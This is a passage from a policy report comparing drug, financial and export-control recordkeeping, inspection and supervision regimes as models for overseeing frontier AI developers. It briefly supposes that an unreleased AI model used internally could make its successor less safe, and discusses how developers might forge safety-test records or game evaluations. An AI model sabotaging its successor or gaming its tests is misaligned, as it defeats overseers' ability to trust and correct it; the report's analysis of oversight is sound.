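The rule matters most abroad, where American officials have no power to enter a factory by force but customs officers can stop its shipments at the border. In November 2026 RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* reported warning letters to two makers of active ingredients that had refused to send their records. But, like an adverse inference, the rule does little against a manufacturer that hands over a complete set of forged records.

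### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, once India's largest drug company, deceived the FDA in both the documents it submitted and the records it kept. It sold generic drugs in the United States that it made at two Indian plants, in Paonta Sahib and Dewas.

The clearest falsehoods concerned stability tests. Ranbaxy's annual reports to the FDA for several antibiotics gave false dates for some tests of stored samples. The company had run those tests weeks or months later than reported. It had also run tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, that should have been months apart. Samples had waited for unknown periods in a refrigerator that the reports didn't mention. Most drugs break down more slowly in the cold, so refrigeration can make a drug's shelf life look longer than it is.

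The factory records were also incomplete. *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, a law firm's summary of the government's account, adds that Ranbaxy failed to alert the FDA when drugs broke down too quickly. The company kept distributing an acne drug for thirteen months after it had failed stability testing, and waited several months to recall a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain.

Outside consultants warned Ranbaxy about manufacturing violations in 2003 and 2005. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager there, investigated the company's data at his superior's request and found false figures for drugs it sold in many countries. He resigned the next year and wrote to the FDA. Officials then took nearly eight years to close the case.

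| Date | Event | Months since Thakur's tip |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur contacts the FDA | 0 |
| February 2006 | Inspectors visit Paonta Sahib | 6 |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocks imports of more than 30 drugs from the two plants | 37 |
| February 2009 | The FDA stops reviewing applications that rely on data from Paonta Sahib | 42 |
| January 2012 | Ranbaxy accepts a court-supervised settlement | 77 |
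| May 2013 | An American subsidiary pleads guilty | 93 |

Patients could go on receiving drugs from both plants for the two and a half years between the first inspection and the import ban. The FDA said in 2009 that it had no evidence that the Ranbaxy drugs then on sale were harmful. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company had falsified the tests meant to detect a problem.

Ranbaxy USA pleaded guilty to three felonies under the drug law and four counts of making false statements to the FDA, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. It agreed to pay $150 million in a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million in a civil settlement. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) called this the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer to that date. Prosecutors charged no executives.

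Eban (2013) reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* that a court in Baltimore unsealed a lawsuit by the whistleblower, Thakur, on the same day. He had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. His share was about $48 million.

Neither approval nor inspection would have exposed Ranbaxy so fully by itself. FDA reviewers had approved its drugs, and inspectors learned from an insider where to look. But the duty to file annual reports helped turn suspicion into a criminal case, because investigators could compare the dates in those reports with the laboratory's own records.

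### Bribed reviewers and swapped samples

Ranbaxy deceived the FDA's reviewers, but in the late 1980s some of the reviewers were themselves corrupt. The 1984 law had brought a rush of applications for generic drugs. The first copy on the market could win much of the trade, so a place near the front of the queue was worth a great deal of money.

Mylan, a generic drug manufacturer, suspected that the FDA was favouring its rivals and hired private detectives. They searched the rubbish of Charles Chang, an FDA chemist who supervised other reviewers, and found signs of gifts from a drug company. Mylan took the evidence to a congressional subcommittee led by John Dingell. Chang and several colleagues later pleaded guilty to crimes connected with payments or gifts from companies they regulated.

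The investigations that followed also uncovered false evidence. Two companies, Bolar and Vitarine, had obtained approval for copies of Dyazide, a blood-pressure drug, by passing off the brand-name product as their own in the samples sent for testing. The tests therefore compared Dyazide with itself, and even an honest, careful reviewer would have seen an excellent match in the results.

The approval process had failed in two unrelated ways, and the government responded mostly by adopting methods from inspect-on-demand. In 1990 the FDA began a programme of factory inspections before approval, to check applications against the original data. It also required laboratories to keep samples of the drugs they had compared in bioequivalence tests, which makes a swap like Bolar's much riskier. A 1991 policy lets the agency stop reviewing a company's applications when it finds a pattern of false data,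 and the agency used it against Paonta Sahib in 2009. A 1992 law added the power to bar people and companies from the generic drug business.

Of the two problems, the bribery is probably the more worrying for an AI regulator. A licence to release a frontier model could be worth far more than a place in the approval queue for a blood-pressure pill, and only a few officials might understand the evidence well enough to judge it.

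### Announced and unannounced visits

For decades, FDA inspectors arrived at American plants without warning but gave foreign plants advance notice. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) gives the agency's reasons, which include visas, travel, translators, safety and the high cost of a wasted trip. RAPS reported that an official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers that a foreign plant could get up to 12 weeks' notice. The official also objected to the FDA's use of interpreters supplied by the company under inspection.

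Advance notice makes tampering cheaper. A company subject to surprise inspections has to keep false records ready all year, while one that gets 12 weeks' notice can wait for the letter before forging them. In the formula from the previous section, the company with notice pays the cost of tampering, k, only when an inspection is coming, so the expected cost falls from k to p × k. For Tamarack, this would be a drop from $5 million to $1 million. In practice, the company may benefit more from knowing which documents the inspectors are likely to want.

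The FDA also rarely inspected foreign plants. Scientific American reported that the agency inspected domestic plants every two years but foreign ones only about once every seven to 13 years. In fiscal year 2009, the FDA inspected 1,015 domestic plants and 424 foreign ones.

In January 2014 Altaf Lal, the head of the FDA's India office, began a pilot programme that replaced long advance notice with short notice or none for all inspections in the country. His staff booked inspectors' travel through the American embassy because people in the FDA's office had been leaking plans to the industry. Fearing another leak, they moved the first visit, to a Ranbaxy plant, from Monday to Sunday. Eban recounts that the inspectors found dozens of workers backdating forms for the inspection they expected the next day, and a notebook listing the documents they still had to forge.

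Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious finding, "Official Action Indicated", rose by almost 60% under the pilot. But she gives no underlying counts, and the pilot had no comparison group of Indian plants that still received notice.

A 60% rise in serious findings could mean that inspectors caught more of the plants breaking the rules, or that more plants were breaking them. As an invented example, suppose serious findings rose from 20 to 32 per 100 inspections. If 40 of every 100 plants were breaking the rules throughout, inspectors went from catching half of them to catching 80%. The figures would be the same if inspectors always caught half and the number of offending plants rose from 40 to 64. The FDA might also have picked worse plants after the Ranbaxy case, or sent stricter inspectors. *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts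 Pressure on Agency* describes letters from lawmakers concerned about how widely outcomes varied in the agency's foreign inspections.

The workers who backdated forms are good evidence that better detection explains part of the rise, since they were forging records for an inspection they expected the next day, but they don't show how much of the rise it explains. If the pilot had lasted long enough for plants to clean up, the number of serious findings might have fallen, and anyone who judged the programme by that number would have thought it was failing.

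The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015 and went back to giving advance notice of routine inspections. It later told a journalist only that it had made the decision after an evaluation.

GAO was still raising the same concern in January 2022, when the pandemic had delayed the FDA's plans for new trials of unannounced visits and independent translators. GAO recommended that the FDA follow established practice in designing the trials. A new pilot began in India and China that March, and Congress later asked the FDA to compare announced and unannounced inspections by cost and violations found. By October 2025, according to Sweeney, the pilot was about 61% complete. Staffing, logistics and cost had slowed it, and the evaluation was unfinished.

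The FDA expanded the practice without waiting for the result, announcing in May 2025 that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants. FDA (2026) reports that the unannounced share of its inspections in India rose from 47% in the 2025 fiscal year to 87% in the part of 2026 it had counted by August. In China the share rose from 19% to 61%. The number of unannounced visits in the two countries also rose, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

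FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* reports that 93% of inspections in China had an acceptable outcome in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with 92% in the United States, 87% in India and 98% in Europe. Older results like these now look hard to interpret, because the 2025 figures suggest that most Chinese plants knew when inspectors were coming. Chinese plants may have been as good as American ones, but with advance notice they could also have looked as good while being considerably worse. If China's rate now falls, that alone won't prove that its factories have deteriorated.

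A better study would randomly choose which of a group of similar plants receive notice of inspections. A plant has no time to change its conduct before the first surprise visit, so any difference between the groups in what inspectors first find would come from detection. Researchers could then buy and test tablets from both groups over the following years to measure conduct without relying on inspectors' findings.

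The FDA may not have enough people for many more visits of either kind. Sweeney counted 210 investigators in the office that inspects drug plants, 20 of them in a group dedicated to foreign work. In March 2026, RAPS reported that she said the agency couldn't make routine visits every two years because it was concentrating on the highest-risk plants.

### Why inspection can work in a drug factory

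A drug factory is well suited to inspection because it is supposed to do the same thing every day. The FDA has approved a recipe, a process and a set of limits, so an inspector knows what a proper record should contain and can spot deviations. The records must also agree with each other. Someone who invents a week of sterility tests needs matching entries for the staff, equipment and supplies used, and one overlooked delivery note can expose the forgery. Frontier AI models give an inspector less to check records against, since each new model may be trained and tested differently.

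Officials can check a company's records against physical samples of the drug. If a file gives a tablet's strength as 500 milligrams and the reserve sample contains 430, the company can't fix the discrepancy with better paperwork. A sample is less useful for proving when a test took place, which is what Ranbaxy lied about. An AI developer could keep an exact copy of each released model, which, unlike a tablet, wouldn't decay. Officials could repeat Tamarack's 200 attempts on that copy if the developer had also kept the safeguards and settings used with the model.

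The FDA can also stop sales, and can do so quickly when the drugs are imported. Its officials may refuse a shipment that appears to be adulterated, without first proving a crime in court. For example, Ranbaxy's import ban came more than four years before its guilty plea.

But stopping sales hurts patients too. Indian plants supply about 40% of the generic drugs that Americans take, and Eban describes political pressure on the FDA to approve more cheap medicine while its inspectors were finding reasons to block it. The FDA has sometimes exempted drugs from import bans to avoid shortages. Regardless of the statute's rules on adulteration, a manufacturer has less to fear from an inspector if it knows its product is hard to replace.

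## Finance: broker-dealer records and resident bank examiners

Financial regulators depend even more on firms' records than drug regulators do, because an FDA inspector who doubts a company's records can test a tablet, while a share trade leaves nothing comparable to test. The main American example is the oversight of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A broker-dealer must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, before it opens for business. After that it needs no permission for individual trades, but it must record each one and show the records to officials who ask.

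### What broker-dealers must record and keep

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long it must keep them. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* begins with the blotter, an itemised daily record of all purchases and sales. Firms also keep ledgers, customer account records, and a ticket for each order that shows its terms and the times the firm received and executed it.

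The ticket can reveal a problem that the blotter does not show. Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares at 10:02, when the price is $50, and the broker buys them at 10:40 for $51. The blotter shows an ordinary purchase at $51, but the ticket shows a 38-minute delay that cost the customer $1,000.

The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) describes most of these as standard records that any prudent firm would keep anyway. The rules add a minimum retention period, which varies by record. The main periods in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* are as follows.

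| Record | How long the firm must keep it |
|---|---|
| Blotters and ledgers | 6 years |
| Order tickets, bank statements, and messages about the firm's business | 3 years |
| Terms on which a customer opened an account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports that check customer accounts for unusual activity | 18 months |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm and any successor |

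Records in the first two rows must be easily accessible for the first two years. A firm that leaves the business must still keep its records until the retention periods end.

When the SEC asks for a record, the firm must supply it "promptly", or "immediately" if it is in an electronic system. The rule sets no deadline in hours. A senior executive or an outside party with access to the system must sign an undertaking, filed in advance, to download the records for officials if the firm doesn't. A company that stores records for a broker-dealer must also promise not to impede an examination, so the firm can't blame its cloud provider for a refusal.

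Inspectors can't rely on a firm's records without checking them, because records can be forged. Bernard Madoff's investment business invented its customers' trades for years and produced paperwork to match. But a real trade leaves records with the other party and with the clearing house that transfers the shares. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency's staff had examined or investigated Madoff's firm five times since 1992 without verifying his trades through an independent third party. One request to the clearing house could have exposed him. Usually no second party has its own copy of the records from an AI developer's safety tests, so a forged transcript is harder to catch than a forged trade.

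### Two ways to store an electronic record

From 1997, broker-dealers could keep records electronically only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known in the industry as WORM ("write once, read many"). The first systems used optical disks, and the SEC later accepted software that blocks changes until the retention period ends. In October 2022, the SEC added the option of using an editable system with a complete audit trail.

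If a clerk enters an order for 10,000 shares and later changes it to 1,000, a WORM archive keeps the first entry unchanged and stores the correction as a separate entry. An audit-trail system changes the order to 1,000 but records the change, its date and time and, where applicable, who made it. The trail must contain enough information for an examiner to re-create the original order for 10,000 shares.

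Firms had complained that WORM didn't suit the systems they used for business, where a customer's account may change many times a day. They had to copy records into a separate archive used only for the regulator. The SEC accepted that an audit trail could protect the original records just as well, while letting firms use one system for both business and regulation. It kept WORM as an alternative so that firms that had already paid for WORM archives did not have to replace them.

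Neither form stops someone from making a false entry in the first place. A WORM archive would preserve the false "3" in Tamarack's test report. With an audit trail, an administrator who can edit the trail can also hide changes to the records. The rule requires firms to keep the trail authentic and reliable but doesn't prescribe a technique, such as a hash chain.

Both forms also depend on someone configuring them correctly. In June 2019, staff at JPMorgan's broker-dealer were trying to fix a project to clear out old files and ran deletion tasks on messages from early 2018. The archiving vendor had told them that the system would block the deletion of anything the firm still had to keep. But the vendor had not applied the retention settings to one email domain, and the tasks permanently deleted about 47 million emails.

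In at least 12 investigations, eight of them the SEC's own, regulators had asked for some of the emails that JPMorgan deleted. According to NBC Chicago, JPMorgan told only one of the eight SEC teams that the deletion had compromised its response. The SEC described the effect on the investigations as "unknown – and unknowable" in its 2023 order, which fined the firm $4 million.

### Business on private phones

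The SEC's largest recordkeeping campaign concerned messages that had never reached a firm's archive. Rule 17a-4 covers all communications relating to a broker-dealer's "business as such", but staff at many firms discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email on phones their employers did not monitor. Lawyers call such messages "off-channel" communications.

The first case, in December 2021, was against JPMorgan's broker-dealer. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the firm admitted that the practice was firm-wide and that the supervisors responsible for enforcing its policy took part. The firm often did not search employees' personal devices when it answered subpoenas. The same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2021), which regulates derivatives markets, announced a separate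 $75 million penalty.

In September 2022 the SEC (2022) settled with 16 more firms from 11 financial groups.

| Groups | SEC penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, including Barclays, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs | $125 million | $1,000 million |
| Jefferies and Nomura | $50 million | $100 million |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $10 million | $10 million |

The day's penalties came to $1.8 billion, including the derivatives regulator's $710 million, according to Shearman's *SEC And CFTC Orders Concerning Electronic Communications*. The campaign eventually reached more than 100 firms. The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since the 2022 fiscal year, but one action can cover several affiliates. The last group of firms settled in January 2025, for between $600,000 and $12 million each.

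An adverse inference would have been hard to apply in these cases. Nobody can list in advance the texts a trader will send, so an archive with missing texts looks the same as a complete one. The SEC found the messages only because the firms collected them from the personal devices of a sample of staff.

The SEC instead penalized firms for failing to keep the messages, and the penalties bore little visible relation to what the messages might have contained. Eight groups of different sizes each paid $125 million. That would be a heavy penalty if the missing texts were trivial, but a light one for a firm concealing a billion-dollar fraud.

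### Fines without proof of harm

After the change of administration in January 2025, critics of the campaign took over the SEC. In October, ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025) quoted the new chairman, Paul Atkins, calling the campaign "not the way a regulator should act". The following March, Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers that the SEC would no longer prioritise off-channel cases that involved no other violation (Nicodemus, 2026). In April the SEC (2026) went further, saying that its past cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and had misallocated the agency's resources.

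The usual reply is that no one can find the harm when records are missing. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports the regulators' argument that off-channel messages are often impossible to recover and that losing them can impede investigations. In 2021, JPMorgan acknowledged that its recordkeeping failures had deprived SEC staff of evidence, in some instances permanently. If an agency required proof of harm before punishing missing records, it would treat the firms that hid the most evidence most leniently.

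But the reply doesn't settle the matter, because the SEC did recover some messages. If the sampled phones had been full of evidence of fraud, more fraud charges would probably have followed. The lack of further charges supports the critics, but only modestly, because the samples covered only some employees, and anyone with something to hide had time to delete the worst messages before handing over a phone.

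Critics also objected that no firm could fully comply. Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps* recounts the case of Qatalyst Partners, which had been fighting the practice since 2008. It trained its staff every year, gave them a text service that kept copies, and from 2020 required them to use company devices for business. Some used private apps anyway. The firm reported itself and paid no penalty, but in 2024 the SEC still sanctioned it for failing to ensure its employees "always" followed the policy. Uyeda and fellow commissioner Hester Peirce said this treated reasonable care as perfection. They also asked whether texts that have replaced spoken conversation should count as records at all.

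The strongest recent argument for the rule comes from an alleged fraud. The SEC accuses representatives of Arete Wealth Management, a broker-dealer, of recommending a fraudulent oil and gas offering without disclosing their pay, and of texting investors to hide the sales from their own firm. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the recordkeeping charge. *Litigated Off Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) notes that the judge was unmoved by the commissioners' criticism, observing that for now "the rules say what they say". The judge did reject one theory of fraud, based on the use of hidden messages to conceal the conduct.

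The written duty therefore remains in force, although the SEC has mostly stopped bringing cases based on it alone. The agency has refused to reopen old settlements, and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, fined a broker-dealer $750,000 for off-channel messages in January 2026. In May a fund industry group asked for a looser rule for investment advisers, according to ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). Firms still can't safely ignore the duty, because federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, and a future commission could fine a firm for texts its staff send today.

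A law on AI records could avoid part of this dispute by focusing on records that software writes automatically. A trader can always use another phone, but an AI agent can normally use only the tools someone has connected to it, so requiring complete records is more reasonable. Whether an agent's prompts and reasoning count as records is a separate question. Part of the dispute would also remain, because employees who decide to release a model despite a bad test can text each other about it as easily as bankers can.

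### Shredding at Arthur Andersen

The penalties for off-channel messages mostly punished neglect. Deliberate destruction can be a crime, although the best-known American prosecution for it ended in failure.

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. On 12 October of that year, as Enron's accounting problems mounted, an Andersen lawyer reminded colleagues of the firm's document policy, which called for staff to discard papers they didn't need to support an audit. A week later, Andersen learned that the SEC was making inquiries at Enron. On 23 October the partner in charge of the Enron audit told his team to follow the policy, and large-scale shredding began. It stopped only after the SEC sent Andersen a subpoena on 8 November.

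A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. The law then in force made it a crime to "corruptly persuade" another person to destroy documents needed in an official proceeding. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict even if the firm honestly believed it was acting lawfully. They also hadn't required the jury to find a link between the shredding and a particular proceeding Andersen had in mind. The Court observed that a manager who tells staff to follow a valid document policy does nothing wrong in ordinary circumstances.

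The victory came too late to save Andersen's business. Clients had left, and the firm had stopped auditing public companies in August 2002. Losing its clients and its licence to audit was a far larger penalty than the trial court's $500,000 fine.

Congress had already responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. One section, 18 USC 1519, makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record in order to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant persuaded someone else to do it, and the investigation need not have begun if the defendant acted in contemplation of it. The act also requires auditors of public companies to keep their working papers for at least five years, which the SEC extended to seven.

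The offence also covers any "tangible object", and in *Yates v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court had to decide whether this included fish. John Yates was fishing in the Gulf of Mexico when an officer found 72 red grouper on his boat that appeared to be under the legal length and told him to keep them until he reached port. Prosecutors said Yates had his crew throw them overboard and substitute others. The Court overturned his conviction under section 1519 by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority read "tangible object" to mean one used to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive.

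After *Yates*, section 1519 more clearly covers shredding a batch record than pouring a drug sample down the sink, though other obstruction laws may cover the sample. Tamarack's transcripts are plainly records. Its employee's false "3" could also be a crime if prosecutors could prove that the employee meant to obstruct a federal matter. If only a state agency had authority over the test, prosecutors would have to look to state law. Section 1519 also does little about a record that nobody made. It covers an employee who deletes an incriminating text to frustrate investigators, but probably not a firm that simply never archived the text.

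### Review that checks only disclosure

American securities law also has prior review, but with a narrower aim than the FDA's. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must generally file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks, and it cannot complete any sales until the statement takes effect. SEC staff read the statement and send written questions, and the company revises it until the staff have no more.

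SEC staff check whether investors are getting the information they need, not whether the shares are a good investment. A company with no profits and a poor chance of survival can go public if it says so clearly. The prospectus must state that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities. Some American states can also block an offering whose terms they consider unfair.

By default, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing, much as a drug application did under the 1938 law. Companies normally waive that deadline to give SEC staff time to finish their review. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when most of the staff were on leave, the travel-software company Navan used the 20-day rule to go public.

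Staff who review the statement don't have to verify every number, because others who could lose money have a reason to do so. If the statement contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

Under this kind of review, Tamarack would have to disclose its 18 failures but could then release the model. This approach works better for investors than it would for the public, because an investor who reads that a company may fail can refuse the shares or pay less for them, while people whom a pathogen might infect would have no such choice, however candid the disclosure.

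### Examiners inside the banks

Large banks face much closer oversight than broker-dealers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stations examiners in the offices of the largest ones. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies. These officials don't approve each loan, but they can order a bank to correct its practices and can restrict its business if it refuses.

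Examiners spend most of their time on daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They also meet the bank's staff, from directors to specialists, and choose some subjects to examine in depth. They usually start with how the bank manages its risks and turn to the underlying data when something looks wrong. An examiner's legal right to see almost anything, and the time to look at one company continuously, matter more than a desk in the building. British regulators generally supervise banks from their own offices.

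Continuous access makes forgery harder. If officials received Tamarack's transcripts on the day of the test, the company would have to forge them as it produced them and keep the forgery consistent with what staff said at the next meeting.

Some evidence suggests that closer supervision makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that rank lower in their own districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile earnings, without lower profits or slower growth. However, all of these banks were already supervised, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI, where supervision would be new.

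Access alone did not prevent JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses in 2012. The OCC had about 65 examiners on site when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate subcommittee found that the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of that year. The bank left important information out of some reports, but other reports disclosed breaches, and the OCC did not follow up on them.

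At Silicon Valley Bank, officials noticed many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

### Continuous supervision of AI companies

Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues for applying this approach to AI. Supervisors would have wide access to information and discretion over what to examine. They could also prohibit, delay or undo the release of a frontier model, or order changes to it. These powers would distinguish them from the evaluators AI companies have offered to admit voluntarily.

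One argument for giving supervisors continuous access is that a review before release can come too late to prevent theft or harm from internal use. If a developer uses an unreleased model to help build its successor, for example, the model could make the successor less safe. With continuous access, a supervisor could see test results, internal monitoring data and records of the model's reasoning while there was still time to act.

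Discretion also makes a test harder to game. If Tamarack knows that officials will examine only its pathogen result, it can prepare for that, but preparing is harder if they may ask about anything. Dedicated teams are expensive, but the cost is easier to justify than in most industries because only a handful of American companies build frontier models. The government could also charge those companies fees to cover it, as it does with banks.

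The comparison with banks is weakest on standards. Bank examiners have established measures of capital, liquidity and potential losses, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Supporters of supervision see this as a reason to prefer flexible judgment to fixed rules, which new models might make obsolete. But without an agreed measure, companies also have less protection against arbitrary officials, and the public has more difficulty telling when officials are too lenient.

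The best-known danger of the bank model is that officials become too lenient. Economists call it regulatory capture when officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Some may hope for a well-paid job there, while others start to see problems as the company does after years of meetings with the same capable people. Supervision makes this worse because officials have wide discretion and use most of it in secret, having promised confidentiality in return for cooperation.

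Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014, and in them supervisors sounded reluctant to press Goldman. Segarra said she had lost her job for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. Because the recordings are evidence of only one team's habits, they don't show how common those habits were.

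Wills lists several safeguards from banking and nuclear power. Agencies can move supervisors to another company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a firm they oversaw, or have outsiders review their work. They can also send one team to examine the same subject at several companies, which makes it easier to spot a lenient judgment at one of them.

Some of these safeguards would be harder to use in AI. Five years is long enough for several generations of models, so an official could grow close to a company well before the first rotation. If officials moved more often, the agency would lose some of the detailed knowledge that justifies a dedicated team. A long wait before joining a developer would remove one temptation, but because there are so few frontier companies to work for, it might also deter the specialists the agency most needs.

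## Export controls: a licence before shipment, records after it

Unlike a bank examiner, who can order a bank to correct a bad decision, an export official may have no power over goods that have already left the country. The Export Administration Regulations therefore require a licence before some shipments and records of nearly all. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules. They cover most American goods, software and technology apart from weapons, and some foreign products made with American technology.

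### Which exports need a licence

An exporter first looks up its product on the Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive items into numbered categories. Whether it needs a licence depends on the category, the destination, the buyer and the buyer's purpose. Most exports don't need one. A seller can ship an office chair to Germany without a licence, but would need one if the buyer were on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations it considers a risk.

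When an export needs a licence, the departments of Defense, State and Energy may also review the application. Under a 1995 executive order, a department that doesn't respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection. The exporter cannot treat silence as approval, and may not lawfully ship until BIS grants the licence.

A licence exception lets an exporter skip the application if the shipment meets set conditions. The exporter itself decides whether the shipment qualifies, much as a company does under self-certification. For certain less powerful AI chips, a 2023 rule created an exception that still required advance notice. An exporter had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping them to China, so that officials had time to object.

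### What exporters must keep

Part 762 of the regulations requires records of all these exports, whether they need a licence, use an exception or need neither. It also covers negotiations, according to OMB.report's copy of the text, *EAR Part 762*. The logistics company C.H. Robinson lists memoranda, notes, correspondence, contracts and books of account among the records covered. A salesperson's email asking who will really use some chips could therefore be a record that must be kept, even if the sale falls through.

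Exporters must keep records for five years from the latest of several events. PocketLaw's *Period of retention* reproduces the list, which includes the export itself, any known re-export or diversion, and any other end to the transaction. If a company ships chips to France in March 2027 and learns that the buyer re-exported them in September 2029, it must keep the file until September 2034. The word "known" weakens the rule, because an exporter can avoid restarting the five years by never asking where its chips went.

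BIS, customs and other agencies with jurisdiction over an export can ask for these records, according to the Aviation Suppliers Association's *Record Keeping for Exports* (2017). Section 762.7 requires companies to produce them for inspection and copying, without charge. The software vendor Shipping Solutions says that once an agency has requested records, a company may not destroy them without written authorisation, even after the five-year retention period ends.

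The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a civil penalty of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation by BIS, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. If an illegal sale earns a profit of half its price, a fine of twice the price deters the seller only if the chance of having to pay it is more than one in four.

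Lying to BIS and failing to keep records are violations in their own right. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports of American items, including as a buyer. Such an order can harm a manufacturer that depends on American parts far more than a fine would.

### Approving a buyer once, and checking after delivery

BIS created the validated end-user programme in 2007 to approve buyers instead of individual shipments. A committee from several departments reviews a company in an eligible country, considering factors such as its customers, security and compliance record. If the company is approved, exporters can send it specified items without individual licences. In return, the company must keep records and allow American officials to visit.

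This saves a lot of paperwork. Samsung and SK Hynix were running chip factories in China under such approvals when BIS announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw them at the end of the year. The agency expected the change to produce about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. But a mistake about a validated buyer affects every later shipment until someone discovers it, so the programme relies more on inspections than ordinary licensing does.

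For other buyers, American officials carry out end-use checks. They may visit a buyer before BIS decides on a licence, or afterwards to see whether the goods are where they should be. An official visiting a data centre can compare the serial numbers on its servers with the shipping records. To find out who has been renting the chips from another country, the official would also need the data centre's customer records and access logs.

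A foreign government can block a check. Under a policy from October 2022, if a buyer's government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the buyer to its Unverified List. Exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply buyers on that list. After another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List. The policy resembles an adverse inference, except that the buyer is penalised for its government's refusal. It seems to have had some effect in China. In December 2022, BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing checks, but moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because their government was still preventing checks.

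### Licensing AI chips in late 2026

The rules for advanced AI chips depend on where the chips go, who owns the buyer and who will use the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them on 19 November 2026 with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). One trigger is based on total processing performance, a measure of chip performance. A data centre that rents out more than 12 million units of it (roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips) to Chinese companies is providing a "significant" amount, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

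Suppose an American exporter wants to sell 1,000 H200s.

| Buyer | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company in China | Yes. BIS decides case by case if the exporter supplies the required evidence, and otherwise presumes denial |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in France | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2026 |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia | No, if it meets reporting requirements |
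| A French data centre with French customers | No |
| A French data centre that will rent all the chips to a Chinese company | Yes, with case-by-case review |

BIS treats Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil the same way as Malaysia because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The rules for Chinese companies also apply to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. Renting chips to run commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, does not trigger the data-centre rule.

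The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, requires an exporter selling to China to show that American customers won't face delays and that the processing power it sends to China and Macau stays below half of what it has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also describe the buyer's security and customer screening procedures, and list intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

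Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the licence application. The laboratory chooses the sample and must have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. The exporter chooses the laboratory, as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors, but BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time.

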